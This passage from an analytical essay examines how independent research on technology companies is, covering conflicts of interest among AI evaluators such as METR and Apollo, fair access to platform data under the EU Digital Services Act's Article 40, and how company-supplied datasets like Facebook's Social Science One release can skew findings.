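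OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, in November. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way.

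| Arrangement | What the company can do | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently | Which redactions METR considers highly relevant |
| METR's earlier review for Anthropic | Veto the review or redact any part | That the company had these rights and made no redactions |
| METR inside Anthropic | Redact non-public information, with no veto over findings | That redactions occurred and whether findings depend on them |
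| Apollo inside OpenAI | Request redactions, or decline to confirm what staff said | How redactions and refusals limit the conclusions |

### The case against METR's independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Anthropic's comparison of METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. A bank examiner works for the government and the bank cannot remove them, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees could keep track of a company with thousands.

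The rest of Gyges's case concerns personal and financial ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives further examples. An Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small, and that people from the leading laboratories are well suited to evaluating models.

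Gyges's financial argument is weaker. Free model use is worth money, but METR uses it for research and doesn't turn it into income. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suggests that the money was probably meant for METR from the start, but admits to having no proof of this.

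METR has answered part of the criticism. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, a post on the Alignment Forum, METR stated that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. That is a fair reply to the accusation that it pretends to be a regulator, but it also makes Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners harder to defend.

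The most persuasive evidence for the critics comes from METR, which acknowledged in its report on the pilot that its need for good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It offered them the silent exit partly for that reason, and it was slow to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and an evaluator that wanted to please the companies could have kept all of this to itself. But these effects come from depending on the companies for access, and independent funding would not remove that dependence.

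By the definition used here, METR's analysis is independent and its conclusions are largely independent. Its data are not, and Anthropic strongly influences how much of the evidence the public can see. A reviewer could accept the arrangement as a source of informed outside judgement but should not treat it as an audit.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Better disclosure would take little effort, and the gap between 20% and 49% shows how much room there is for improvement. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals and authors to correct papers with missing declarations. They also suggest that independent authors replace the standard phrase about competing interests with a specific statement that they have never been funded by, collaborated with or worked for any social media company. Funders could then direct money to independent researchers, and editors could look for independent reviewers.

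Disclosure does much less to counter industrial selection. Even if all fifty researchers in the company's favoured group declared their funding on every paper, the share finding harm would still be 33%. Readers might notice that the funded papers found less harm, but they could not tell from the declarations whether the money or the method caused the difference, or which method was more accurate.

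It also cannot replace evidence that a company has withheld. METR was far more open about the redactions in its report than most authors in the social media study were about their ties, yet outsiders still cannot check the reasoning that relied on the missing material. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra thinks the science of these risks is too young for outsiders to verify companies' claims as an auditor checks accounts. Anthropic's reason for secrecy may be sincere, since the details could help competitors. A reviewer could ask for a second independent expert to see the redacted evidence, so that the public would not depend on one evaluator's reading of it.

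Other measures take some control away from the company. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to Google DeepMind staff, Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts and so cannot prepare its model for them. The same article reports that, from January 2028, an Illinois law will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance. Although these audits will be mandatory, the developers will still be the auditors' clients.

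Holman and Bruner warn that independent funding, which seems an obvious remedy for industrial selection, can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. Public funders usually reward researchers with strong records, and company money may have helped to build those records. In the example above, a funder that awarded grants in proportion to published papers would give two thirds of its money to the group the company had chosen.

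## Was access to data and company resources fair?

A research team that is completely independent of a company may still be unable to study it, because the company holds the data and decides who may use them. Kirkham's second question is whether researchers got their access through a fair process. He argues that access now depends on a company's patronage and an academic's connections. He wants a "fair, merit-based and independent process" instead, but does not set out its rules.

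### How access shapes a field

Researchers can answer some questions about a platform from outside, by surveying its users or collecting public posts. For others, they need the company's help. Only Facebook could run the contagion experiment, and only LinkedIn could vary the contacts it suggested to members. Even without running an experiment, researchers usually need the company's logs to find out what users saw, rather than what they posted. Similarly, anyone can pay to query a commercial AI model, but only its developer can provide an unreleased version or a record of what other people have asked it.

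A company that chooses who gets access will tend to favour friendly researchers, even if nobody intends this. Suppose two equally able academics ask for the same data. One recently published a paper that embarrassed the company, and the other has worked well with its staff before. The manager handling requests will find the second request easier to approve, since the lawyers already have a signed contract on file and nobody senior is likely to object. The manager may believe that the second academic is the more reliable partner.

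As with industrial selection, the chosen researchers' advantage then grows. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that top journals prefer studies with large datasets, so these researchers publish well. If a company later switched to choosing on merit, it would probably still pick many of them.

### What a fair process needs

A reviewer could test a process for granting access against six conditions:

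- **Open call.** Any qualified researcher can find out what is on offer and apply for it.
- **Published criteria.** Applicants know beforehand how the selectors will judge them, which makes it harder to invent a reason for turning down a critic.
- **Outside selection.** Someone other than the company chooses. The company can advise on security or explain what its data contain, but it has no vote.
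- **Reasons for refusal.** A rejected applicant learns which criterion they failed, and can correct a mistake or spot a pretext.
- **Appeal.** Someone who did not make the first decision can overturn it.
- **Equal terms for critics.** A researcher whose work might hurt the company gets the same data as anyone else, at the same time and price, and under the same contract.

Meta's joint studies of the 2020 US election are an example of invitation-only access. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team and could choose colleagues only from people who had worked with Meta in an earlier data-sharing programme, Social Science One. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta also had to approve every experimental design.

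This arrangement fails most of the conditions. Researchers who had stayed out of the earlier programme could not join, however good their ideas, and because there was no application process, there were no refusals to explain or appeal. Letting the academic leads choose reduced Meta's influence over the selection somewhat, but Meta's past choices had already limited the pool. Meta could fairly reply that the election date was fixed and that it needed people it could trust with sensitive data at short notice. Those reasons may justify choosing researchers this way for one hurried project, but they don't justify doing so routinely.

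### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The most complete alternative is Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law regulating online platforms. It gives independent researchers a legal right to platform data in the public interest. *Finally, Access* (Ohme and Seiling, 2026) describes this right as the first of its kind. Before the DSA, researchers relied on whatever the platforms volunteered, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

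The right covers platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as "very large", meaning that each has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. The designated services include some from Meta, Google, TikTok, X and LinkedIn, according to *Digital Services Act*, a legal summary by Peers (2026) updated in October 2026.

Researchers have two routes. For data that are already public, such as posts that anyone can see, they apply directly to the platform under Article 40(12). Non-profit organisations can use this route as well as universities. For internal data, they apply under Article 40(4) to a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the DSA, and must first become "vetted researchers". The text of the article, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, sets seven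 conditions. Applicants must:

1. belong to a research organisation, such as a university;
2. be independent from commercial interests;
3. disclose who is funding the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and confidential;
5. show that they need these data, for this length of time, and that the request is proportionate;
6. use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures that platforms take against them;
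7. commit to publishing their results free of charge.

The university can be anywhere in the world, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Act on Data Access*.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets detailed rules for applications to access data. Each applicant files proof of affiliation, a declaration of independence and a promise to publish. The team also describes the data it wants, the planned research, the risks to privacy and security, and its safeguards. It should also name each funder and give the amount, nature and duration of the support.

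The declaration of independence covers commercial interests "relevant to the specific project". Read literally, this would let someone with an old Google grant study TikTok. But Tech Policy Press' *Reading the European Commission's Proposed Implementation of DSA Article 40* noted that the draft rules left national regulators to define independence. A strict definition could exclude many of the field's experienced researchers, since the most published authors in leading journals almost always have company ties.

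The limit to systemic risks still leaves researchers a wide range of topics, because the DSA's list includes the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. The Commission's rules also list the results of platforms' own experiments among the data researchers can request. An outside team could therefore ask for records of LinkedIn's tests if it could show that they were relevant to a systemic risk such as discrimination. But it would be limited to the tests LinkedIn had chosen to run, because Article 40 doesn't give researchers the power to run new experiments.

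### Who decides, and how a platform can object

The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides on the application. This is often Ireland, which had 15 of the 25 services designated at the time of Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025). Researchers can file with the coordinator in their own country instead, but that office only gives an opinion and passes the application on.

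If the coordinator approves, it sends the platform a formal order called a reasoned request. The platform can ask for changes only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose another way to meet the request. Under the Commission's rules, commercial considerations should not automatically lead to refusal, though they may justify tighter safeguards.

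| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator | 80 working days, or longer with reasons |
| Ask for changes to the order | Platform | 15 days |
| Rule on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Finish mediation | Mediator and parties | 40 working days |

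A platform that used every step could delay access to the data until nearly eight months after the application, even if the coordinator met all its deadlines. The coordinator can shorten the delay by declining mediation, and if mediation fails, the coordinator's decision stands.

As written, Article 40 meets most of the six conditions. The call is open, the criteria are public, a regulator selects the researchers, rejected applicants get reasons, and the platform cannot object to a researcher for being a critic. Appeal is the weakest point. A platform that dislikes a decision can ask for mediation at its own expense, but a rejected researcher has no similar option and would have to go to court.

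Letting a regulator choose who gets access also carries a risk, because governments have their own reasons to prefer some research over others. In its *Submission to European Commission Delegated Act on DSA Article 40 Data Access* (2023), the digital rights group CDT Europe asked for an independent advisory body with its own budget, partly to guard against corporate capture and government overreach. The final rules let coordinators consult outside experts with no ties to the applicants or the platform, but do not require them to.

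### The record up to late 2026

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. Catalina Goanta, Anda Iamnitchi and a colleague, a team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar at Dutch universities, applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it had failed five of the seven conditions.

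Some of the failures were technical. All three worked full time at universities, but they could not prove it because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They also had not said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Their security plans, which had satisfied research funders, fell short too.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They treated the application like a grant proposal, but now see it as a legal procedure that requires help from a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff. They also defend the high standard, since the data could reveal some of Europe's most serious vulnerabilities. But a procedure that needs this much support will favour wealthy universities. It also favours people who have worked with a platform and know what data it keeps, because other applicants must describe data they have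 never seen. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data to reduce this problem.

*Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, mainly for data from social media platforms. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) cites an official as saying that no researcher had yet obtained access. That was still true in September, when Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave a conference talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Weller also found the platforms' data catalogues superficial. So after more than ten months, no application for internal data had been approved under the fairest procedure available. The regulators are short of staff and the procedure is new,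 so these results may be a poor guide to how it will work in five years.

The route to public data has produced more results, and they depend heavily on the platform. In March 2026 Bruns reported on Snurblog that X had rejected about three quarters of applications while TikTok had approved about three quarters. The gap is what one would expect when each company judges requests to study itself, though the two platforms may have received different kinds of application. Some platforms also demand information that Article 40 does not require. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a German think tank, had already described significant hurdles in the first requests, and the Commission had asked 17 platforms how they were complying.

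In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in its first such decision under the DSA, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. On 16 July 2026 it accepted X's plan to comply and gave the company six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (2026). It has also accepted binding commitments from the shopping site AliExpress.

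Most of the court rulings so far concern which companies the strictest rules cover. The EU's General Court rejected challenges by Zalando and Amazon, which have both appealed, and in October 2026 it rejected one by the adult site Stripchat. Peers notes that EU case law has not settled whether private parties can sue a platform for breaking the DSA. If they cannot, researchers wrongly denied data by a platform must rely on the Commission or a national regulator to act. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026) does report interim victories in European courts for greater access to data.

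Since August 2026 the DSA's strictest rules have also covered ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine because it can search the web and the DSA has no category for AI services. OpenAI's work with MIT on emotional reliance drew on conversations that no outside team could have obtained. An independent team could now apply for similar data, because the DSA's list of systemic risks includes mental well-being. It is unclear whether the team would get the data, partly because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and people seeking comfort from a chatbot may not be using that function.

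### The closing of other routes

Article 40 came as platforms were closing off the ways researchers had been getting data. In the mid-2010s, most social media companies let academics collect large amounts of data through application programming interfaces (APIs), which allow one computer program to request data from another. Companies restricted this access after the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an academic's app.

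Meta later closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for following how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. X ended affordable access for academics and, according to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, told some researchers to delete all the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. A set price like this is the same for critics and supporters, but very few academics could pay it, so a reviewer should ask who can realistically use an offer as well as who may apply.

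Researchers without API access can try scraping, using software to collect what a website displays. Companies try to stop this with technical barriers and sometimes legal action. Facebook threatened the Ad Observatory at New York University, which collected data from volunteers about the advertisements they saw. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that had used scraped data to report a rise in hate speech after Elon Musk bought the company. A federal judge dismissed the case in 2024, and X appealed. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit is expensive to defend against, so a small group may decide not to risk another study.

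### Access to AI models

AI companies control access differently because they sell the use of their models to the public. A researcher who wants to know how a chatbot answers questions about vaccines can ask it. The main obstacles are the cost of asking thousands of questions and the company's terms of service.

Some companies help researchers pay for access. In 2025 OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered up to $1,000 of free use of its models, and Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program offered free use for work on AI safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). Both programs accepted applications from outside researchers, which is fairer than an invitation-only scheme. But each company chose the recipients and the topics, so a proposal on a subject that did not interest the company, such as the company's effect on competition, had less chance of support.

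The terms apply even to researchers who pay in full. OpenAI's terms in 2025 forbade customers to reverse-engineer its models, bypass its safety measures or use the output to develop competing models. Anthropic's rules forbade attempts to bypass its safeguards without its approval. The rules against bypassing safeguards have an obvious purpose, since the same methods could help a criminal. But testing whether safeguards work usually involves trying to bypass them, so a researcher may have to either ask the company for permission or risk losing an account. A published exemption for good-faith testing, with an outside body to settle disputes, would be fairer.

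Companies give deeper access to very few organisations. Anthropic appears to have given METR access without an open competition, and OpenAI appears to have chosen its outside assessors the same way. Invitation is easier to justify here than for most platform data, because evaluators see unreleased models and trade secrets, and few organisations have the skills. A company could still publish its requirements for evaluators and explain its refusals. In a survey of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's members, 72% of the AI researchers called developers' lack of transparency a major barrier.

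Researchers can study open-weight models without a company's permission, because anyone can download and inspect them. But findings about these models may not apply to the closed models that most people use, and they do not show how a company's customers behave.

### Privacy, security and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to be careful about whom they give access to their data and documents. Cambridge Analytica got its data from an academic. A leak of private messages would harm people who never agreed to take part in research. Internal documents about a recommendation system could help competitors, or spammers who want to exploit it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Receives Grant To Design Ethical Review Process for Research Access to Corporate Data* accepts that companies have legitimate concerns about showing trade secrets to outside reviewers.

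Companies sometimes weaken their argument that data is too sensitive to share with researchers by sharing it with others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Facebook cited privacy when it restricted researchers' data but gave private companies less restricted data for free. Bruns records a similar complaint that, during the debate over Article 40, platforms called their data too sensitive for researchers while regularly selling it to customers.

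These concerns are also mostly about how researchers use data, and much less about who they are. Article 40 treats the two separately. A coordinator can require researchers to analyse the data in a secure environment, where they can't take a copy away and the operator logs what they do. It can also end their access if they stop meeting the conditions. A company that applied the same safeguards to everyone would have little reason to favour researchers it is friendly with.

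Another way to protect the data is to let researchers state their hypotheses and have the platform test them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) raises the objection that industry research often produces results in line with the industry's interests. The arrangement would widen access, but researchers would have to trust the company's work.

### Refusing to publish

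Kirkham would ideally extend freedom of information law to large technology companies. Since that needs legislation, he proposes that academics act themselves by having journals and conferences refuse a paper if other researchers had no fair access to the resource behind it. He argues that a respected journal should not endorse such a study, because nobody can replicate it or check whether the company picked out convenient data. He adds that publishing it rewards the author for having connections, which is unfair to academics without them.

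The first reason is strong, but it is more about checking results than choosing researchers. How a company chooses a team doesn't determine whether the team can share its data. Even a team that won access in an open competition might be forbidden to show the data to anyone. Journals that care about reliability could directly require that someone independent be able to examine the data.

The second reason is about careers. Elsewhere in the same paper, Kirkham suggests a milder remedy, that universities should not count papers supported by large companies as full publications when they decide on promotions. He also says there that such papers should be reviewed and published. This is hard to reconcile with refusing them, unless he means to refuse only those where access was unfair, which at present could be nearly all of them.

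A strict rule would therefore have serious drawbacks. The LinkedIn study would have failed it, and researchers would have lost rare experimental evidence on how people find jobs. The Facebook contagion study would also have failed, and the public might never have heard about the experiment.

Threatening to refuse papers could still help persuade companies to share their data. Companies want their researchers to publish in leading journals and conferences, partly to recruit talented staff, so editors have some of the leverage that Stanford's review gets from controlling grants. One journal acting alone would probably lose papers to a rival. If the leading journals in a field acted together, companies might open their data rather than give up publishing.

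Editors could use that leverage without refusing every paper. They could require authors to explain how they got access, who selected them, and whether the company had turned anyone else away. They could also publish only if the company agreed to let a second team, chosen by the journal, examine the same data under the same safeguards. A company with a real privacy problem could meet this condition by providing a secure environment. Editors would then refuse a paper only when the company could safely let a critic check the work but would not.

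## Did the company's data and resources shape the findings?

A research team can win access through a fair competition, analyse the data honestly and still reach a wrong answer because of what the company supplied. Kirkham's third question, about skewed resources, concerns this problem.

Design bias is a skew in a study's findings caused by the choice of question, measure, sample, duration or statistical threshold. Any researcher can introduce it. A company that supplies the data can also introduce it, even unintentionally and without taking part in the analysis, because it has made some of these choices before researchers receive the data.

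### Social Science One

In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook promised to let academics study how people shared links and misinformation. Gary King, a social scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, set up a nonprofit called Social Science One to vet the researchers. Charities contributed $11 million for the projects, according to Stanford Law School's *Researchers Finally Get Access To Data On Facebook's Role In Political Discourse*.

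The founders expected the data in about two months, but it took twenty to prepare. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily blame the delay mostly on Facebook's reading of privacy law. The company sometimes argued that EU data protection law and an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission barred researchers from analysing data on individuals, even with names removed. King and Persily disagreed, but conceded that it was Facebook that had paid a $5 billion fine. Facebook (2020) reported spending more than $11 million and assigning over 20 full-time staff to the work.

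Facebook gave researchers access to the data in February 2020, after a wait that Axios' *Facebook finally gives researchers access to promised data* (2020) put at nearly two years. The dataset covered 38 million web links that users had shared between January 2017 and July 2019, with over 10 trillion figures on who had viewed, clicked or shared them. Facebook kept its promise not to choose the researchers or approve their papers.

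To protect privacy, Facebook left out links with fewer than about 100 public shares and added random noise to the counts. It disclosed both steps, and its *URL Shares FAQ* warned that researchers who ignored the noise could get even the direction of an effect wrong. King helped develop software that corrected for the noise.

A third problem, which nobody warned the researchers about, was that the dataset was incomplete. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino discovered this in 2021 when he compared the data with a report that Facebook had published on its most popular posts. Facebook had accidentally left out every American user with no detectable political leaning, about half of its users in the country. Bak-Coleman and colleagues mistakenly describe the missing users as those with identified political preferences. Data from other countries did not appear to be affected, according to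 The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* reported that Facebook apologised on a call with about three dozen researchers. *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* (Smith, 2021) reported that some said they had lost months of work and that doctoral degrees were at risk. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to a published paper explaining that it covered only half of American users.

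### How missing records change an average

Suppose that a share *m* of users is missing, that the users present have an average of *P*, and that the missing users have an average of *M*. The true average is (1 − *m*) × *P* + *m* × *M*, but the study reports *P*. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

Bias = *m* × (*P* − *M*)

Suppose half the users are missing from the data. If fake news makes up 8% of what the remaining users read and 2% of what the missing users read, the study reports 8%. The true share is 5%, so the bias is 0.5 × (8 − 2) = 3 percentage points.

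The formula does not include the number of records, so 10 trillion figures can be as misleading as a thousand. A large gap does not distort the result if the missing users resemble the others, but researchers who have only the company's data cannot check this because they don't know *M*.

Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Research note*, checked Facebook's dataset against browsing records from Nielsen, a research company that tracks a representative panel of Americans on desktop computers. They took 1,000 links that panel members had opened from Facebook in December 2018. The dataset included 84% of the fake news links, 50% of the other news links and 23% of the rest. People share fake news publicly more often than other links, so it was more likely to pass the dataset's threshold of 100 shares.

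Facebook admitted the error about users soon after the researchers published this. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeats the analysis on corrected data. The table combines the results.

| Share of clicks, December 2018 | Fake news | Other news | Not news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen panel, all links | 2.5% | 24% | 74% |
| Nielsen panel, only links also in Facebook's data | 7% | 39% | 55% |
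| Facebook's data as first released | 10% | 38% | 52% |
| Facebook's data after correction | 7% | 36% | 57% |

The formula explains the first two rows. The match rates imply that about 69% of the panel's clicks were missing from Facebook's dataset. Fake news made up nearly 7% of the clicks in the dataset and about 0.6% of the missing ones. Multiplying that difference of 6.2 points by 0.69 gives a bias of about 4 points.

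The missing users raised the figure by another 3 points, from 7% to 10%. So the threshold, which Facebook had announced, distorted this result more than the mistake nobody knew about. Both made Facebook look worse than it was, which is a good reason not to treat every skew as manipulation. In a study of paid disinformation, the same threshold could have made the company look better than it was. It excludes links that spread mainly through advertisements, so the study would probably have underestimated the problem.

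Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by asking a narrower question. In *Beyond the share button*, Giglietto and Marino (2026) used a later version of the dataset, which they describe as limited in scope, and drew conclusions only about widely circulated links.

### Withheld fields

A dataset can cover every participant and still lack the most important information. In 2024, Meta and the Center for Open Science (COS), a nonprofit that promotes transparent research, invited academics to study the well-being of teenagers and young adults on Instagram. Under COS's *Request for Proposals for Research on Social Media and Youth Well-being*, researchers recruit and survey their own participants, who can consent to let Meta share data from their accounts. Each consent covers up to 30 days of data, such as when participants use Instagram, how often they post and how many accounts they follow.

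Meta does not supply the words or images in posts, comments and messages. It also withholds demographic details and "inferred metrics". The demographic details matter less, because researchers can ask participants how old they are.

The lack of content in the data that Meta shares is much more serious. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that, in Meta's own research, material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. If two teenagers each viewed 200 posts a day at those rates, one would see about 21 such posts and the other about 7, but they could look identical in the shared data. A study that found no link between time on Instagram and well-being would therefore be weak evidence that Instagram's content is harmless.

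The permitted topics also make some explanations easier to study than others. Researchers may compare Instagram with other influences on teenagers, such as gaming or family life, or compare countries and cultures. They may also study why Instagram use is associated with well-being, and the request suggests examining whether people's existing beliefs about social media affect the association. A team could propose that Instagram's recommendations explain the association, but would struggle to test this without knowing what Instagram had recommended.

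The organisers explain in the Center for Open Science's *Frequently Asked Questions* that Meta weighed the research value of each kind of data against feasibility and the privacy of participants and other users. The privacy concern is legitimate, since a teenager's feed includes pictures of people who never agreed to join a study. But Meta could sort posts into categories on its own systems and share only the totals. The exclusion of inferred metrics appears to rule this out, and the organisers don't give a separate reason for that exclusion.

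According to Meta's *User Guide for the Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* (2026), updated in June, researchers still cannot access the content of posts and advertisements. The Center for Open Science's *Instagram Data Access Pilot for Well-being Research* lists four studies, at Stanford, Carleton, Princeton and Adelaide. Reviewers were originally due to assess the final reports by December 2025, but none of the four teams appears to have published results yet.

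### Deleted content

Platforms that let researchers collect posts usually require them to delete anything the platform later removes. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that researchers who obey will underestimate how much harmful material there was.

Suppose users write 1,000 posts, of which 50 are abusive, and the platform removes 40 of the abusive ones. The researcher has 960 posts left, and 10 of them are abusive. That is about 1%, compared with 5% of the posts users wrote. If the platform later stops removing abuse, the researcher's figure will rise to 5% even though users are behaving as before.

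A company has a good privacy reason to erase a photograph that its owner has deleted, but that reason does not prevent the company from reporting how many posts it removed for breaking its rules and how many people had already seen them.

Data can also disappear after a researcher has published. An article on the website of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society describes a researcher named Albright who used Facebook's CrowdTangle tool to study pages with suspected Russian links. After his first findings appeared, Facebook announced that it had "fixed a bug" in the tool. The bug may have been genuine, but after the fix other researchers could no longer repeat his work.

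### The choice of measure and duration

X studied a system in which users write notes to correct misleading posts. The company found that people engaged less with a post once it had a note. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that X measured only what happened after the note appeared, when most of the sharing was already over.

For example, suppose a false post would normally get 1,000 shares, 800 of them before the note. If the note halves the remaining 200, the company can truthfully report a 50% reduction, but total sharing has fallen by only 10%. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite later research finding that delays make the notes much less effective.

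The company's measure is useful for testing whether notes influence the people who see them. If they do, the company has a reason to publish notes faster. But that result cannot show that the system does much to stop misinformation. The critics also have a stake in this dispute, because their argument draws on earlier work by two of them.

Short studies can also miss harm. In many experiments, people give up a platform for a few weeks, partly because researchers can hardly find anyone who has never used one. Depression or political hostility that developed over years may not fade in that time. The participants' friends also keep using the platform, so Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a participant to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers. University researchers face this problem too, but a company that supplies only 30 days of data makes it harder to solve.

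### Thresholds for benefits and harms

Researchers often judge a result by its p-value, the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were no true effect. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A study that tests many outcomes needs a stricter standard, because with 20 independent tests and no true effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

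Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that Meta's research has used looser standards for benefits than for harms. An internal study of Facebook's benefits for well-being used a significance threshold of 0.1, and studies that found Facebook increased voter turnout used the conventional 0.05. Meta's joint studies with academics on possible harms in the 2020 election corrected for multiple tests. In one of them, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.076 after correction, so the researchers did not count the effect as significant, though it would have met the threshold in the well-being study.

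The comparison is striking, but it is weak evidence of a deliberate double standard, because it involves a handful of papers by different teams, published up to 14 years apart, and correcting for multiple tests is good practice. A change in votes is also not obviously a harm. Still, a reviewer could reasonably insist that a study use the same threshold for good and bad effects, and report the size and uncertainty of each effect whether or not it meets that threshold.

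### Free computing power and model access

A company can also influence which questions a field studies by offering free computing power or model access only for chosen topics. The field will then produce more papers on those topics, even if each paper is sound. This resembles industrial selection, except that the company chooses between questions instead of people. The missing-data formula does not help here, because a study that nobody ran has no result to compare.

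Aitken and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that resources affect what people study. In their sample of language-technology papers from 2022, 11 of the 50 academic papers analysed how existing methods worked, compared with 5 of the 44 papers with industry authors. They note that such analysis needs relatively little computing power. The sample is small and old, and academics may prefer analysis for other reasons, but a reviewer should still ask which questions a company's free resources could not have been used to study.

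### What a reviewer can check

The most basic record is a data inventory, which lists the relevant data the company holds and shows which of it the researchers received. Meta's user guide is only a partial inventory, because it lists the data Meta will share but describes the rest in broad categories.

A reviewer should also see which data requests the company refused. The Instagram pilot does fairly well on this. Meta judges requests without knowing the researchers' names or hypotheses, and for accepted studies, the request and Meta's reply are public by default. For rejected studies, though, both documents stay private unless the researchers release them. A list of refusals will also miss requests that researchers never made because the guide had already ruled them out.

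An outside audit of a small sample would have caught the Social Science One error. If an auditor with access to Facebook's systems had picked 20 American users at random and checked whether the dataset counted their activity, about ten would have been missing. The chance of finding all 20 present was roughly one in a million. Smaller gaps take larger samples to detect, and an auditor would need to check about 300 users to have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% were missing.

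Researchers cannot rely on the company to guarantee its data. Meta gives no warranty that the Facebook data linked to an election survey are accurate or complete, according to the codebook published by the American National Election Studies (ANES, 2023). If an auditor cannot get inside the company, an independent source like the Nielsen panel is the next best option, but it may reveal a problem without identifying the cause. In their first paper, Allen and colleagues could not fully explain a gap between 7% and 10%, which turned out to be caused by the missing users.

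Finally, a reviewer can compare the researchers' earliest proposal with their final plan to look for questions they dropped after talking to the company. The Instagram pilot gave researchers at least four weeks to revise their plans after learning what Meta would not provide. A team could change its question at that point for purely practical reasons, and readers of the final paper might never know. For accepted studies, the initial proposal is also public by default, so an outsider can make the comparison.

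### Preregistration and registered reports

Companies and their academic partners often point to preregistration as a safeguard, in which researchers post a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they begin. In a registered report, peer reviewers also assess the plan in advance, and the journal agrees to publish the study whatever the results. Both practices make it harder to hide an unwelcome result or invent a hypothesis to fit the data.

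Neither controls what the company supplies. In the worked example above, a team that followed its plan perfectly would still have reported 8% instead of 5%. Researchers also depart from their plans. One of the 2020 election studies disclosed three dozen deviations. Meta's temporary measures against harmful content during the research became known only later. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that a company could analyse its data privately and offer academics a registered report only if it liked the answer. They also worry that readers will unfairly distrust independent researchers, who often have to reanalyse existing data and cannot easily preregister.

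The Center for Open Science (COS) replies that reviewing studies before the results are known reduces the pressure to find something exciting. Its request for proposals cites research linking registered reports to less publication bias and better quality. Tim Errington, its senior director of research, said in a COS announcement that the partnership with Meta was "setting new standards for how industry and academia can work together". Meta does not help choose the studies, and other academics can apply for the data to reproduce the results.

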